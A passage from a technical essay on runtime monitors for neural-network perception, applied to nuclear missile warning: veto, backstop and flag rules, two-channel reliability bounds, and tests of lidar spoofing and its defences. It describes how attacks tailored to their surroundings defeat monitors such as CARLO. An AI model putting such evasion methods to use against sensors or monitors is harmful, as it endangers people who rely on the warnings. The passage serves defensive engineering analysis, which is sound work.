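When engineers cannot give the monitor a simpler problem than the network's, they can have it check for signs that the network's output is wrong. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a second model to predict when an object detector has missed a person. This may well catch errors, but the monitor is then a learned component too, like Vanderbilt's.

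Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a small neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One checks that the aircraft is on the kind of approach the network was designed for. Another compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checks whether values inside the network fall within the ranges that produced correct detections in training. The network made an error on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 test images. With all three monitors running, 10.5 per cent of the images had an undetected error.

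This improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the monitors also rejected many correct answers (31.1 per cent of all images, or 39 per cent of those the network had got right). About 18 per cent of the answers they accepted were still wrong, which is only slightly better than the network's original error rate. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut undetected errors to about 12 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system's availability is too low for safety-critical use. They deliberately used a simple method to compare images, so a better network and more sophisticated monitors might improve the results.

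The image monitor did much better when the researchers corrupted the test images, but it was too cautious. When they added a small amount of noise, it caught every error but rejected almost all the images, even though the network still got 68 per cent right. The system can report these rejections to its user. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, along with its confidence and the source of its data. A person reading a missile warning could then distinguish "no missile" from "no reliable answer".

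A monitor can also check whether the parts of an answer fit together. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. A neural network marks the four corners of a runway in an image and estimates the uncertainty of each. Software then does the following:

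1. It calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, using the runway's known dimensions.
2. It works out where the corners should appear in an image taken from there.
3. It compares these points with the network's corners and rejects the answer if the differences are too large for the stated uncertainties.

The check is possible because four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation need only six numbers. The two spare numbers let the monitor detect a contradiction. A test with simulated errors shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres. No aircraft position could produce the resulting shape, and the monitor's scores for these cases were clearly separate from those for normal images.

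If all four corners are wrong in a consistent way, they can perfectly match the view from a different position, and the monitor will accept the wrong answer. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes less effective as errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. A missile warning monitor that used the laws of ballistic flight to reject impossible tracks would likewise fail to reject a false track that obeyed those laws.

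A third approach is to act cautiously because the perception system's estimate may be wrong. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the single estimate with a set of possible states that includes the true one with a probability the user chooses. The monitor permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. The paper applies this method to an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi.

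Miao and colleagues use a similar idea to correct a car's perception. They invert the perception contract to find which true states could have produced a given output. If the network estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, and in fog that estimate could mean anything from 14 to 22 metres, the controller can act as if the distance were 14. They tested this in 45 simulated driving scenarios in which the original system had broken a safety rule. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73 per cent) and added only 2.8 per cent to the average completion time in the corrected scenarios. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to sets of possible states that did not always contain the true one. They built the sets from data with a neural network, so the method reduces risk but does not provide the kind of proof that Perception Simplex does.

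Caution is also harder when the safest choice is unclear. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) finds that filters that rely on a single estimate tend to allow collisions as the error grows, while filters that allow for every possible state become too conservative when an obstacle could be passed on either side. A car can at least slow down when its state is uncertain, but a missile warning monitor has no equally obvious cautious choice when its set of possible states includes both an attack and no attack.

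## What would a safe override be when the output is a warning?

A missile warning system has no harmless fallback comparable to stopping a car, because staying silent could miss incoming missiles and issuing an alert could raise a false alarm.

In the early 1990s, a US advisory committee examined whether the nuclear command system could both prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and ensure that forces would promptly carry out an authorised order. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, gives the shorthand for these two requirements as "assure/assure-against". Meeting both requirements is also difficult for a warning monitor, because a measure that prevents false alarms can easily cause misses.

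### From braking to warning

The parts of a simplex design carry over to missile warning unevenly:

| Part of the design | A car approaching a wall | A missile warning system |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor checks | The car's position and speed | Sensor data and the learned component's report |
| The safety limit | Do not hit the wall | Do not warn of an attack that isn't happening, and do not stay silent during one that is |
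| How the monitor knows the limit is near | It calculates the stopping distance | It cannot know, because that depends on whether missiles are really in flight |
| What the fallback does | Brakes | Suppresses, issues, delays or qualifies the report |
| Time available | Usually seconds or less | Minutes, which come out of the leaders' time to decide |
| Cost of a needless override | A short delay | A missed attack or a false alarm |

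The safety limit is the hardest part of a simplex architecture to apply to a warning system. Engineers would have to replace it with rules a monitor can check, such as "issue no report from a sensor that has failed its self-test" or "issue no report of a track that breaks the laws of ballistic flight". They could verify software that enforces these rules, but a report can satisfy both and still be wrong.

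Warnings have no real equivalent of the safe set. A car in its safe set stays safe as long as the fallback is in control, but a warning is already right or wrong when the system sends it. The system can only correct it afterwards, if there is time.

The closest equivalent to braking is delay: a monitor could hold a doubtful report until a radar could detect any missile. But the delay would reduce the time left to decide whether to retaliate, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates could be less than 20 minutes after the system detects a launch. If the radar needed another 8 minutes, a president with 20 minutes would have only 12 left.

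Engineers also can't copy the simplex switch unchanged. If a simple detector replaced the learned detector's answer whenever the two disagreed, the output would always be the simple detector's answer, and the learned detector would have no effect. To be useful, the simple detector must either override in one direction only or leave disagreements to someone else.

### Veto, backstop and flag rules

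This leaves three ways to combine the detectors. Under a veto rule, a warning goes out only if both report a launch. Under a backstop rule, either can issue a warning. Under a flag rule, the system warns if both report a launch, does not warn if neither does, and tells people when the detectors disagree.

An invented example shows the tradeoff. Suppose the learned detector catches 99 per cent of launches and gives a false alarm for 1 in 1,000 harmless events, such as sunlight on a cloud. The simple detector catches 90 per cent and gives a false alarm for 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, the results for 1,000 launches and 100,000 harmless events would be, on average:

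| Which detectors report a launch | Launches | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 891 | 1 |
| Only the learned detector | 99 | 99 |
| Only the simple detector | 9 | 999 |
| Neither | 1 | 98,901 |

The veto rule therefore detects 89.1 per cent of launches, with 1 false alarm in 100,000 harmless events. The backstop rule detects 99.9 per cent, with about 1,100 false alarms in 100,000 harmless events. Compared with the learned detector alone, the veto rule cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 but makes misses about 11 times as common. The backstop rule cuts misses by a factor of 10 but makes false alarms 11 times as common.

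The flag rule refers 10.8 per cent of launches and about 1.1 per cent of harmless events to people. Its error rates depend on how they respond. If they treat every flag as an alarm, the rule gives the same results as the backstop rule, and if they ignore every flag, it gives the same results as the veto rule. If they always side with the learned detector, the results are the same as using that detector alone.

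In this example, people also have to judge about 92 per cent of flags correctly before the flag rule reduces both kinds of error. If they judge 90 per cent correctly, the whole system detects 98.8 per cent of launches, with 1.1 false alarms per 1,000 harmless events, which is slightly worse than the learned detector alone. If they judge 99 per cent correctly, the system detects 99.8 per cent of launches, with about 0.12 false alarms per 1,000 harmless events. People might reach 92 per cent if they have information that neither detector used, such as a later radar report or the status of a sensor.

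Which detector raised the alarm also matters, because real launches are rare. Suppose there are 1,200 harmless events for every launch, the ratio the Space Force gave for its satellite tracks. A launch reported only by the learned detector then has a 1 in 13 chance of being real, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for one reported only by the simple detector. A display that showed only "detectors disagree" would hide this difference.

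The workload seems manageable in peacetime. At the Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential events a month, operators would get about 70 flags, or two or three a day. It would be harder to manage during conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Iran, when, Hayes notes, hundreds of missiles may be fired in a day. On a day with 300 launches, operators would have to judge about 32 flags for real missiles, as well as those for harmless events.

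### When the detectors share errors

All these figures assume that the detectors err independently. Suppose instead that the simple detector repeats half, or all, of the learned detector's errors, while each detector's own error rates stay the same:

| | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule: launches detected | 89.1% | 89.5% | 90% |
| Veto rule: false alarms per 100,000 harmless events | 1 | 50 | 100 |
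| Backstop rule: launches detected | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Backstop rule: false alarms per 100,000 harmless events | 1,099 | 1,050 | 1,000 |

Shared errors remove the benefit of each rule but almost none of its harm. If the simple detector repeats every error the learned detector makes, the country would be better off with the learned detector alone. With the veto rule, the system would miss ten times as many launches without giving fewer false alarms. With the backstop rule, it would give ten times as many false alarms without missing fewer launches.

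If the simple detector repeated even one in ten of the learned detector's false alarms, the veto rule would produce 10 false alarms per 100,000 harmless events instead of 1.

Some overlap is likely. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, review experiments in which separate teams wrote different programs for the same task. The programs did not fail independently, and one explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for any program. A dim missile above a bright cloud is probably hard for both a neural network and a simple detector. For two ordinary channels, the probability that both fail is

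P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + covariance

where pfd is a channel's probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it fails when the system needs it to act. The covariance measures how far the same inputs are difficult for both channels. Engineers usually don't know its value and can't easily estimate it.

### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem when one channel is very simple. They had in mind the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and either can shut down the reactor.

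Instead of asking how often the simple channel fails, Littlewood and Rushby ask how likely it is to be imperfect. They call a channel perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. The argument then takes four steps:

1. The system can fail only if the complex channel, A, fails and the simple channel, B, is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
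3. B is either perfect or imperfect for good, so this fact says nothing about whether A will fail on a particular demand.
4. The probability of system failure is therefore no more than p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

The covariance disappears because p_B describes the design as a whole, not its behaviour on one input. Engineers can estimate p_A by random testing and p_B from evidence such as formal proof.

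In practice nobody knows either number exactly, and doubts about one may affect the other. For example, if A fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether the designers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate term, C, and assume that the system always fails if there is a shared fault:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

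Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates for the two channels apart from shared faults. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Improving the channels further would help little. If P_A and P_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. *Modelling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, returns to the problem that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent.

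This result is hard to use for missile warning, partly because it requires a safe state. A reactor has one because it can shut down. *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* lists at least one guaranteed safe state among the assumptions behind the calculation.

The bound also requires a channel that might be perfect. The simple detector in the invented example misses one launch in ten, so it is certainly imperfect, and p_B, the probability that it is imperfect, is 1. The bound is then just p_A, and adding the simple detector does not lower it. Engineers might prove that the detector's code correctly reports every heat source above a certain brightness, but this would not show that the detector catches every launch. Littlewood and Rushby likewise treat how well a measurable property matches the event of interest as a matter of reliability rather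 than perfection, because it varies from case to case.

### Monitors that intervene wrongly

Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a design closer to simplex, in which a complex channel does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if something seems wrong. They call it a Type 1 failure if the monitor fails to act when it should, and a Type 2 failure if it acts when it shouldn't. The total risk per unit of time is at most

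c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B × P₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the losses from each type of failure, and M₁ and M₂ are the rates at which equipment shared by the complex channel and the monitor causes each type. F_A is how often the complex channel fails. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the monitor is imperfect with respect to each type of failure, and F_B is how often it intervenes wrongly if it is imperfect.

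A missed intervention matters only when the complex channel has failed, which should be rare, so a P₁ of 1 in 1,000 is enough to reduce the risk considerably. A wrongful intervention can happen at any time, so Littlewood and Rushby ask for a P₂ of about 1 in a million, unless needless interventions do little harm or testing shows that they are rare.

In a car, c₂ is usually small, but in strategic warning c₁ and c₂ could both be catastrophic. A mistaken intervention by a veto monitor suppresses a real warning, and one by a backstop monitor issues a false warning. Simplex monitors are attractive elsewhere because their mistaken interventions do little harm, an advantage that neither monitor has here.

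An aircraft incident that Littlewood and Rushby discuss shows how a monitor can mistake real data for a fault. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 operating as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled several times and rolled violently. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign that a data link had failed, and triggered an automatic reset. This blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The roll rates were real, and the monitor had worked as its designers specified. A missile warning monitor that rejected implausible data could make the same mistake, because a large nuclear attack would produce data unlike any the system had recorded.

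The other incident involved an alarm that the designers had restricted too much. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this was probably meant to prevent false alarms. The investigators recommended that the device should always be able to trigger the warning, which would make it a backstop that the main computers could not veto. That was sensible for an airliner, because a false fuel warning only makes the pilots check their instruments.

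### When an adversary chooses the input

Littlewood and Rushby define p_A as the chance that the complex channel fails on a "randomly selected demand". They do not discuss adversaries, but p_A would not hold against one, because an adversary does not select demands at random. Suppose a learned detector fails on 1 input in 1,000. An adversary who finds one of those inputs, and can reproduce it, can make the detector fail nearly every time.

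The testing behind p_A loses its value for the same reason. Random tests are valid only if their inputs occur as often as they would in real operation. For nuclear warning, this is a problem even without an adversary. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that data on early warning failures are fortunately scarce, so developers would have to construct simulated data carefully.

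The failure rates F_A and F_B have the same weakness. Littlewood and Rushby assume that situations requiring the system to act arise independently and at a steady average rate, but an adversary can choose when they occur and create many at once.

The probability of imperfection keeps its meaning when an adversary chooses the input, because a perfect monitor never fails on any input. But p_A may then be close to 1, so the bound on system failure is p_B alone. With the figures from Littlewood and Rushby's example, and ignoring shared faults, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

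Only part of the shared term C remains valid against an adversary. A misunderstood requirement either exists or doesn't, and the formula already assumes the worst if it does. A fault in a shared sensor normally happens by chance, but an adversary may be able to cause or imitate one. Likewise, the match between a monitor's rule and a real missile has no fixed reliability if an adversary can design something that fits the rule, or even fake the inputs to both channels.

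### Overrides that already exist

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction already provides several ways to stop or correct a report. The ones Hayes quotes in most detail apply to theater warning, where users accept more false alarms to get warnings sooner.

In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. Hayes stresses that this is not the two-person rule, which requires two people. The second action protects against a slip of the hand but not a mistaken belief, because an operator who is sure a missile is real will press the button again. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow release with one action. This saves a little time but removes the check when a false report may do the most harm. An automatic software check could run in a fraction of a second, so commanders would have less reason to drop it.

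If a site reports a launch that did not happen, it must immediately send a cancellation message and announce the cancellation in a voice conference. If it reports the same missile twice, it must cancel one of the messages. Cancellation works well if troops have taken shelter and can come out again. It is much less reliable as protection against nuclear war, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile launched in response to a false warning. The message may also go unanswered, because staff who poll conference participants should expect some not to respond, particularly during real events.

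If a system fault is causing false reports, the site must prevent more from going out, and may disable its dissemination equipment until staff fix the problem. This is the closest match to a simplex fallback, and it replaces false alarms with silence. A separate rule makes the silence safer by requiring sites to immediately report any change in capability that they expect to last more than two minutes, along with its cause and expected recovery time. Users should therefore know that the site is out of action and not assume that there is no threat.

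The instruction also has something like a flag rule. The Missile Warning Center must determine whether a theater event is real, give users a "worst case" scenario and identify information it knows to be false, so users receive the warning along with any doubts about it.

One override is already automatic. The strategic system sends the same message over a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the duplicate. This is a good job for software because it only has to compare two messages, not judge what is happening in the world.

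### Automatic override or human judgement

One argument for letting the monitor act by itself is that analysts may struggle to process the growing amount of sensor data fast enough in a crisis, as Agahi points out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives another reason, warning that people over-rely on AI and hesitate to override it. If operators nearly always side with the learned detector, a flag rule gives almost no protection, while an automatic veto would still work.

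The case for an override is strongest for equipment faults. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a malfunction. A simpler monitor could handle clear cases, such as a sensor that fails its self-test. Even then, marking the sensor's reports as unreliable would be safer than deleting them, because a damaged sensor may still detect a real missile.

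The main argument for human judgement is that people can use information the detectors don't have. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that any use of AI must preserve human judgement in critical decisions. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. An automatic veto on warnings might comply, since a person would still decide whether to launch, but that person might never learn that a detector had reported an attack.

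A flag is deliberately ambiguous, so a flag rule fits awkwardly with the requirement for "unambiguous" warning, which the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* also quotes from US doctrine. But if two detectors disagree, the evidence is ambiguous, and forcing it into a yes or no only hides this from the people who have to decide.

Automatic override seems right for narrow faults that software can check completely, and flags seem better for disagreements about whether a missile is real. The case for flags depends on operators judging them well, and the invented example suggests that they would need to be very good at it. Exercises could measure how good they are.

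### Fail-safe reviews

A country could examine such questions in a nuclear fail-safe review, a periodic search for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes an American review from the early 1990s, chaired by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and a new one that Congress required in the defence authorisation act for 2022. The Pentagon planned for the new review to cover warning and attack assessment systems as well as weapons, and NTI counted false warning among the dangers it should address. According to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing.

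NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that take AI into account. NTI argues that a promise of human control is not enough, because it is unclear what control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to question them. It also warns that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, including that engineers can test a technology adequately and that systems behave largely as designed. A learned component puts both assumptions in doubt.

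NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that a country can review its own systems without negotiating with anyone, which is a practical advantage. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, considers worldwide adoption of such safeguards the best way to reduce the risk of nuclear blunders. But outsiders may learn little about the results, as large parts of the 1992 review remain classified.

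The familiar fail-safe measures also do little about false warnings. NTI's examples are coded locks on weapons, physical safety switches and the two-person rule. These keep a weapon from firing unless the right people act, so their safe state is a weapon that does not fire. None would stop a launch that a president had properly authorised in response to a false warning. A review of warning systems would instead need to examine, for example, who can suppress a report, whether leaders can see that someone has done so, and how quickly staff can correct a mistake.

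An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch, as regulators do for risks at civil nuclear plants. Designers would then have to assess how the whole system performs instead of just confirming that a person takes part. But a warning system that never issued a warning would easily meet a limit on accidental launches caused by false alarms, so governments would also need to set a limit on missed attacks. Both limits would rely on estimated failure rates, which would not be valid if an adversary chose the inputs.

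## Can a simple monitor recognise a spoofed attack?

A simple monitor can recognise some spoofed attacks, depending on where the false data enter the system. A spoofed attack is false data that an adversary makes to look like a missile attack to the warning system. The adversary might fool only the neural network, falsify one sensor or processing stage, or falsify every source the monitor uses.

| Where the deception enters | What a simple monitor can do |
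|---|---|
| The neural network alone | Give the right answer, if it works by a different method |
| One sensor or one processing stage | Find a contradiction with another sensor, with rawer data or with the laws of flight |
| Every source that the monitor uses | Nothing, because there is no contradiction to find |

Most public tests of such monitors come from research on self-driving cars that use lidar. Designs such as Perception Simplex assume that no one is spoofing the sensors, so the useful tests come from security researchers, who drop that assumption.

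### Inputs that fool only the neural network

Tiny changes to an image can cause a neural network to make large errors. *Synergistic Simplex* cites an experiment in which changing a single pixel was enough. An adversary finds such changes by exploiting what a particular network has learned, so these changes should have little effect on a monitor that measures brightness or speed with ordinary software.

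In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) tested whether attacks designed for one neural network also fool others. They optimised 20 sets of false lidar data to make one network detect a car that did not exist, then tried them on two other networks. None worked, which might suggest that a second neural network would make a good monitor.

But Sun and colleagues then found that none of the three networks had learned that solid objects block light, although the networks process lidar data in quite different ways. A real car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000 laser points, yet the networks accepted fake cars with a small fraction of that number. Attacks that exploited this weakness succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on average. Training on examples of fakes cut the success rate only from 84 to 70 per cent for one network and from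 88 to 80 per cent for another, and both became much worse at detecting partly hidden cars.

A monitor based on known physics is therefore a better choice than a second network. Its output should remain correct when an adversary fools the learned component, but the protection this gives depends on how the system combines the two outputs. The monitor would block the false warning under a veto rule, but the warning would still go out under a backstop rule.

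### A check based on blocked light

Sun and colleagues built a monitor called CARLO on the physics that the networks had ignored. A real car blocks laser beams, so few of them should pass through it. CARLO applies two tests to each car that a network reports:

- **A quick test** calculates what share of the laser points in the car's direction come from behind it. For example, if 140 out of 200 come from the road beyond, the car is probably not there.
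- **A slower test** divides the space that the car supposedly fills into 25-centimetre cubes and calculates what share of them the beams have passed through.

The quick test takes about 5 milliseconds per car and settles the clear cases. The slower test takes about 100 milliseconds, so CARLO uses it only for doubtful cases and averages 8.5 milliseconds.

CARLO cut the average success rate of attacks that faked a car 5 to 8 metres ahead from about 80 per cent to 5.5 per cent. At least 99.5 per cent of the cars it rejected were fake, and the few real ones were all at least 40 metres away. It also withstood attacks that Sun and colleagues designed to defeat it.

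This is a very good result for a check that involves no learning, but it would be a weak defence against an adversary who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5.5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 13 attempts give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds. A single convincing fake missile attack could be catastrophic, whereas a fake car may cause one needless stop.

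### Fakes that fit their surroundings

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that CARLO's success depended heavily on the kind of attack. When the fake car was 30 metres away, CARLO made almost no difference. They then tested fakes that were consistent with real objects nearby, and between 92 and 100 per cent of these attacks succeeded even with CARLO running, depending on the perception software.

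An adversary could also use false data to make CARLO discard a real car, and at 50 metres this could work in more than 40 per cent of attempts. CARLO therefore gave the adversary a new way to cause a miss. A missile warning monitor that suppressed implausible tracks would carry the same risk.

Another check, ShadowCatcher, looks for the empty "shadow" that a solid object casts in lidar data. It stopped more of the attacks, but 58 to 91 per cent still succeeded against software that combined camera and lidar data. It also rejected 64 to 97 per cent of real objects, which would make it useless in practice.

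Hallyburton and colleagues also tested whether combining lidar with a camera helps. Crude fakes generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against three of the four combined systems they tested. The fourth was unreliable even without an attack, with nearly 40 per cent of its detections being false. But all four systems were vulnerable to the fakes that fitted their surroundings. A single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance, so its image can agree with a false lidar object that lies in the same direction as a real one.

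This matters for missile warning because a single infrared satellite also measures direction but not distance. A false radar track along the satellite's line of sight could agree with what the satellite detects. Stereo coverage by two satellites fixes the plume's position, which makes it much harder for a false radar track to match the infrared data.

Checking movement over time did not solve the problem either. Hallyburton and colleagues used standard tracking software that rejects a detection if it is too far from the object's expected position. In one test, they supplied ten false positions over two seconds. The perception software detected eight of them, and the tracker accepted all eight because the movement they showed was physically possible. As a result, a car appeared to be about to collide with the victim.

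Most of the tests added simulated false points to recorded data, and the researchers had not fully demonstrated the attack while both vehicles were moving. Despite these limits, the tests show that a low success rate for one set of attacks is weak evidence that the check will stop an adversary who knows about it and chooses a different attack.

### What newer checks add

Some attacks described in 2025 and 2026 need no false signal. A mirror beside the road can reflect a lidar's own laser beams and make a nonexistent object appear. Every distance measurement is genuine, but the software misinterprets the path the light took. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) points out that many defences treat a disagreement between lidar and camera as a sign of spoofing, which works only if such disagreements are otherwise rare. In missile warning, disagreements between satellite and radar would be common, because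 a radar may not cover the area or may not detect a missile until minutes after a satellite does.

Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, developed a check for these reflections. It uses three physical facts:

1. A reflected beam must pass through the area that the mirror occupies.
2. The mirror is opaque, so the lidar cannot directly measure anything behind it.
3. The light strikes the mirror twice, on its way out and on its way back, so the false object looks dim.

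MirrorGuard finds large flat surfaces that might be mirrors, compares several scans, and removes points that match the pattern of a mirror attack. In nine recordings of real attacks, it removed 96.31 per cent of the false object's points and kept 99.99 per cent of all other points. Of the points it removed, 98.30 per cent were false. In simulated drives without MirrorGuard, the car stopped for a nonexistent obstacle and was hit by the car behind. With MirrorGuard, neither happened in the drives that reproduced the original mirror attack.

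Bouferroum and colleagues also trained five published detectors on the real recordings, and none matched MirrorGuard on both measures. When trained on simulated data instead, the detectors removed far more real points than false ones from the real recordings. MirrorGuard's advantage is encouraging for missile warning, where simulated attacks are nearly the only training data available. But MirrorGuard works because its designers knew what kind of deception to expect. It covers flat, stationary mirrors that are large enough to identify and remain in view for several scans, but not curved or moving mirrors or attempts to hide an object.

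A monitor could also check data closer to the sensor. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that false points from laser jamming are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in a finished lidar image. Its method instead uses the full waveform, which records how much light arrives over time. A monitor that receives only finished tracks may likewise lack the evidence it needs. However, rawer data are often unavailable, and most commercial lidars do not provide the waveform.

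A sensor can also mark its own signal. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a lidar chip that gives its laser pulses a fingerprint and rejects returns that lack it. Under attack, 73 per cent of measurements succeeded with this protection and none without it. The test was a proof of concept in which the researchers applied the fingerprint check to data they had already recorded. Radar designers could use a similar idea because a radar also sends out its own signal. An infrared satellite only receives heat, so it has nothing to mark. A fingerprint also would not expose a mirror, because a mirror reflects the genuine pulse.

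*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares lidar's estimate of a vehicle's movement with one from inertial sensors and wheel rotation, which false laser light cannot affect. If the two differ too much, the system discards the lidar estimate, navigates by the other sensors, and restarts the lidar software when the attack ends. This is essentially a simplex architecture for locating the vehicle. The system detected spoofing-induced errors with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

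The defence works because the vehicle can measure its own movement without observing its surroundings. A warning system cannot measure internally whether missiles are in flight, so it must compare one external observation with another.

### Software that someone has altered

An adversary could also leave the sensors alone and change the software that processes their data. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) address this threat with the Secure System Simplex Architecture, which they developed after the Stuxnet malware reprogrammed industrial controllers, drove motors at damaging speeds and hid the changes from operators.

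S3A adds a check on how long the control program takes to run. Control programs in these systems are simple and repetitive, so their run time varies little, and added malicious instructions usually make them slower. A separate, trusted chip measures the run time and switches control to a fallback if the time is outside the expected range.

In a test on a balancing pendulum, the program normally took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds, and the chip accepted anything from 4.6 to 5.7. The chip could detect a change of about 0.6 microseconds and responded within 5.7 microseconds. An ordinary simplex monitor, which detected the attack only when the pendulum began to move dangerously, took thousands of times longer. Mohan and colleagues give its time as 10 milliseconds in one place and 100 in another. If an adversary defeats the timing check, the ordinary monitor can still protect the pendulum, because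 the trusted chip also contains that monitor and the fallback.

S3A does not check whether the sensor data are true. If a false heat source appears while the software is intact, the program runs in the usual time but produces the wrong answer. A warning system also lacks the second layer of protection, because it has no physical state, like the pendulum's angle, that would reveal the effect of malicious software.

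The timing check may also work poorly for learned components. An adversary could alter a neural network's weights without changing the number of calculations, so the running time would stay about the same. A checksum, which shows whether stored data have changed, would be a better test for this kind of tampering. S3A also assumes that engineers rarely update the program, while one purpose of a runtime monitor is to allow frequent updates to the learned component. Some protection of this kind is still essential, because an adversary who can alter the monitor or the data it receives does not need to spoof the sensors.

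### When every source agrees

If an adversary makes all the monitor's data consistent with a real event, no monitor can detect the deception. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, state this precisely for physical systems under computer control, such as power grids and water networks. An attack u is undetectable if there are two starting states, x₁ and x₂, for which

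y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

Here y stands for the measurements. The left side is y when the system starts in state x₁ and is under attack, and the right side is y when it starts in x₂ with no attack. If the two are identical, any monitor, however sophisticated, must give the same answer in both cases.

Suppose a car's distance sensor always reads 5 metres too high. The readings exactly match those of a car that really is 5 metres further from the wall, so they contain no sign of an attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three types of monitor, which would respond to this car as follows:

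- **A static monitor** examines each moment separately. It would not notice even if the reading suddenly jumped by 5 metres.
- **A dynamic monitor** also uses the laws of motion. It would notice the jump, because no car moves that fast, but not a constant error.
- **An active monitor** also sends test signals. It might tap the brakes and check that the distance reading responds. This would expose an adversary who was replaying old readings, but a reading that is always 5 metres too high would respond correctly.

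Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that active monitors are no better than dynamic ones against the worst possible attack. Dynamic monitors, however, can detect many attacks that static ones miss. Pasqualetti and colleagues also design monitors that detect every detectable attack, but they show that working out which components are under attack is computationally hard.

### Three sensors and one honest reading

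Detecting that something is wrong is easier than recovering the system's true state. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) calculate how many sensors can be corrupted while that state is still recoverable.

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a wall that is 40 metres away. An adversary controls two of them and makes both read 60, so the monitor receives readings of 40, 60 and 60. Either the distance is 40 metres and two sensors are wrong, or it is 60 metres and one is wrong. A majority vote chooses 60, which is incorrect. A rule that chose the outlier instead would fail whenever the adversary controlled only one sensor. The disagreement shows that there is a problem, but not which readings are correct. If the adversary also changes the third reading to 60, all three agree and nothing indicates a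 problem.

A system can correct for any q corrupted sensors only if every two possible states would produce different readings in more than 2q sensors. To see why, suppose two states produce different readings in only 2q sensors. An adversary can make half of those sensors match one state and half match the other. Both states then fit the data equally well if q sensors are assumed to be corrupted.

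With p sensors, the largest number that any system can correct for is

q = ⌈p/2 − 1⌉

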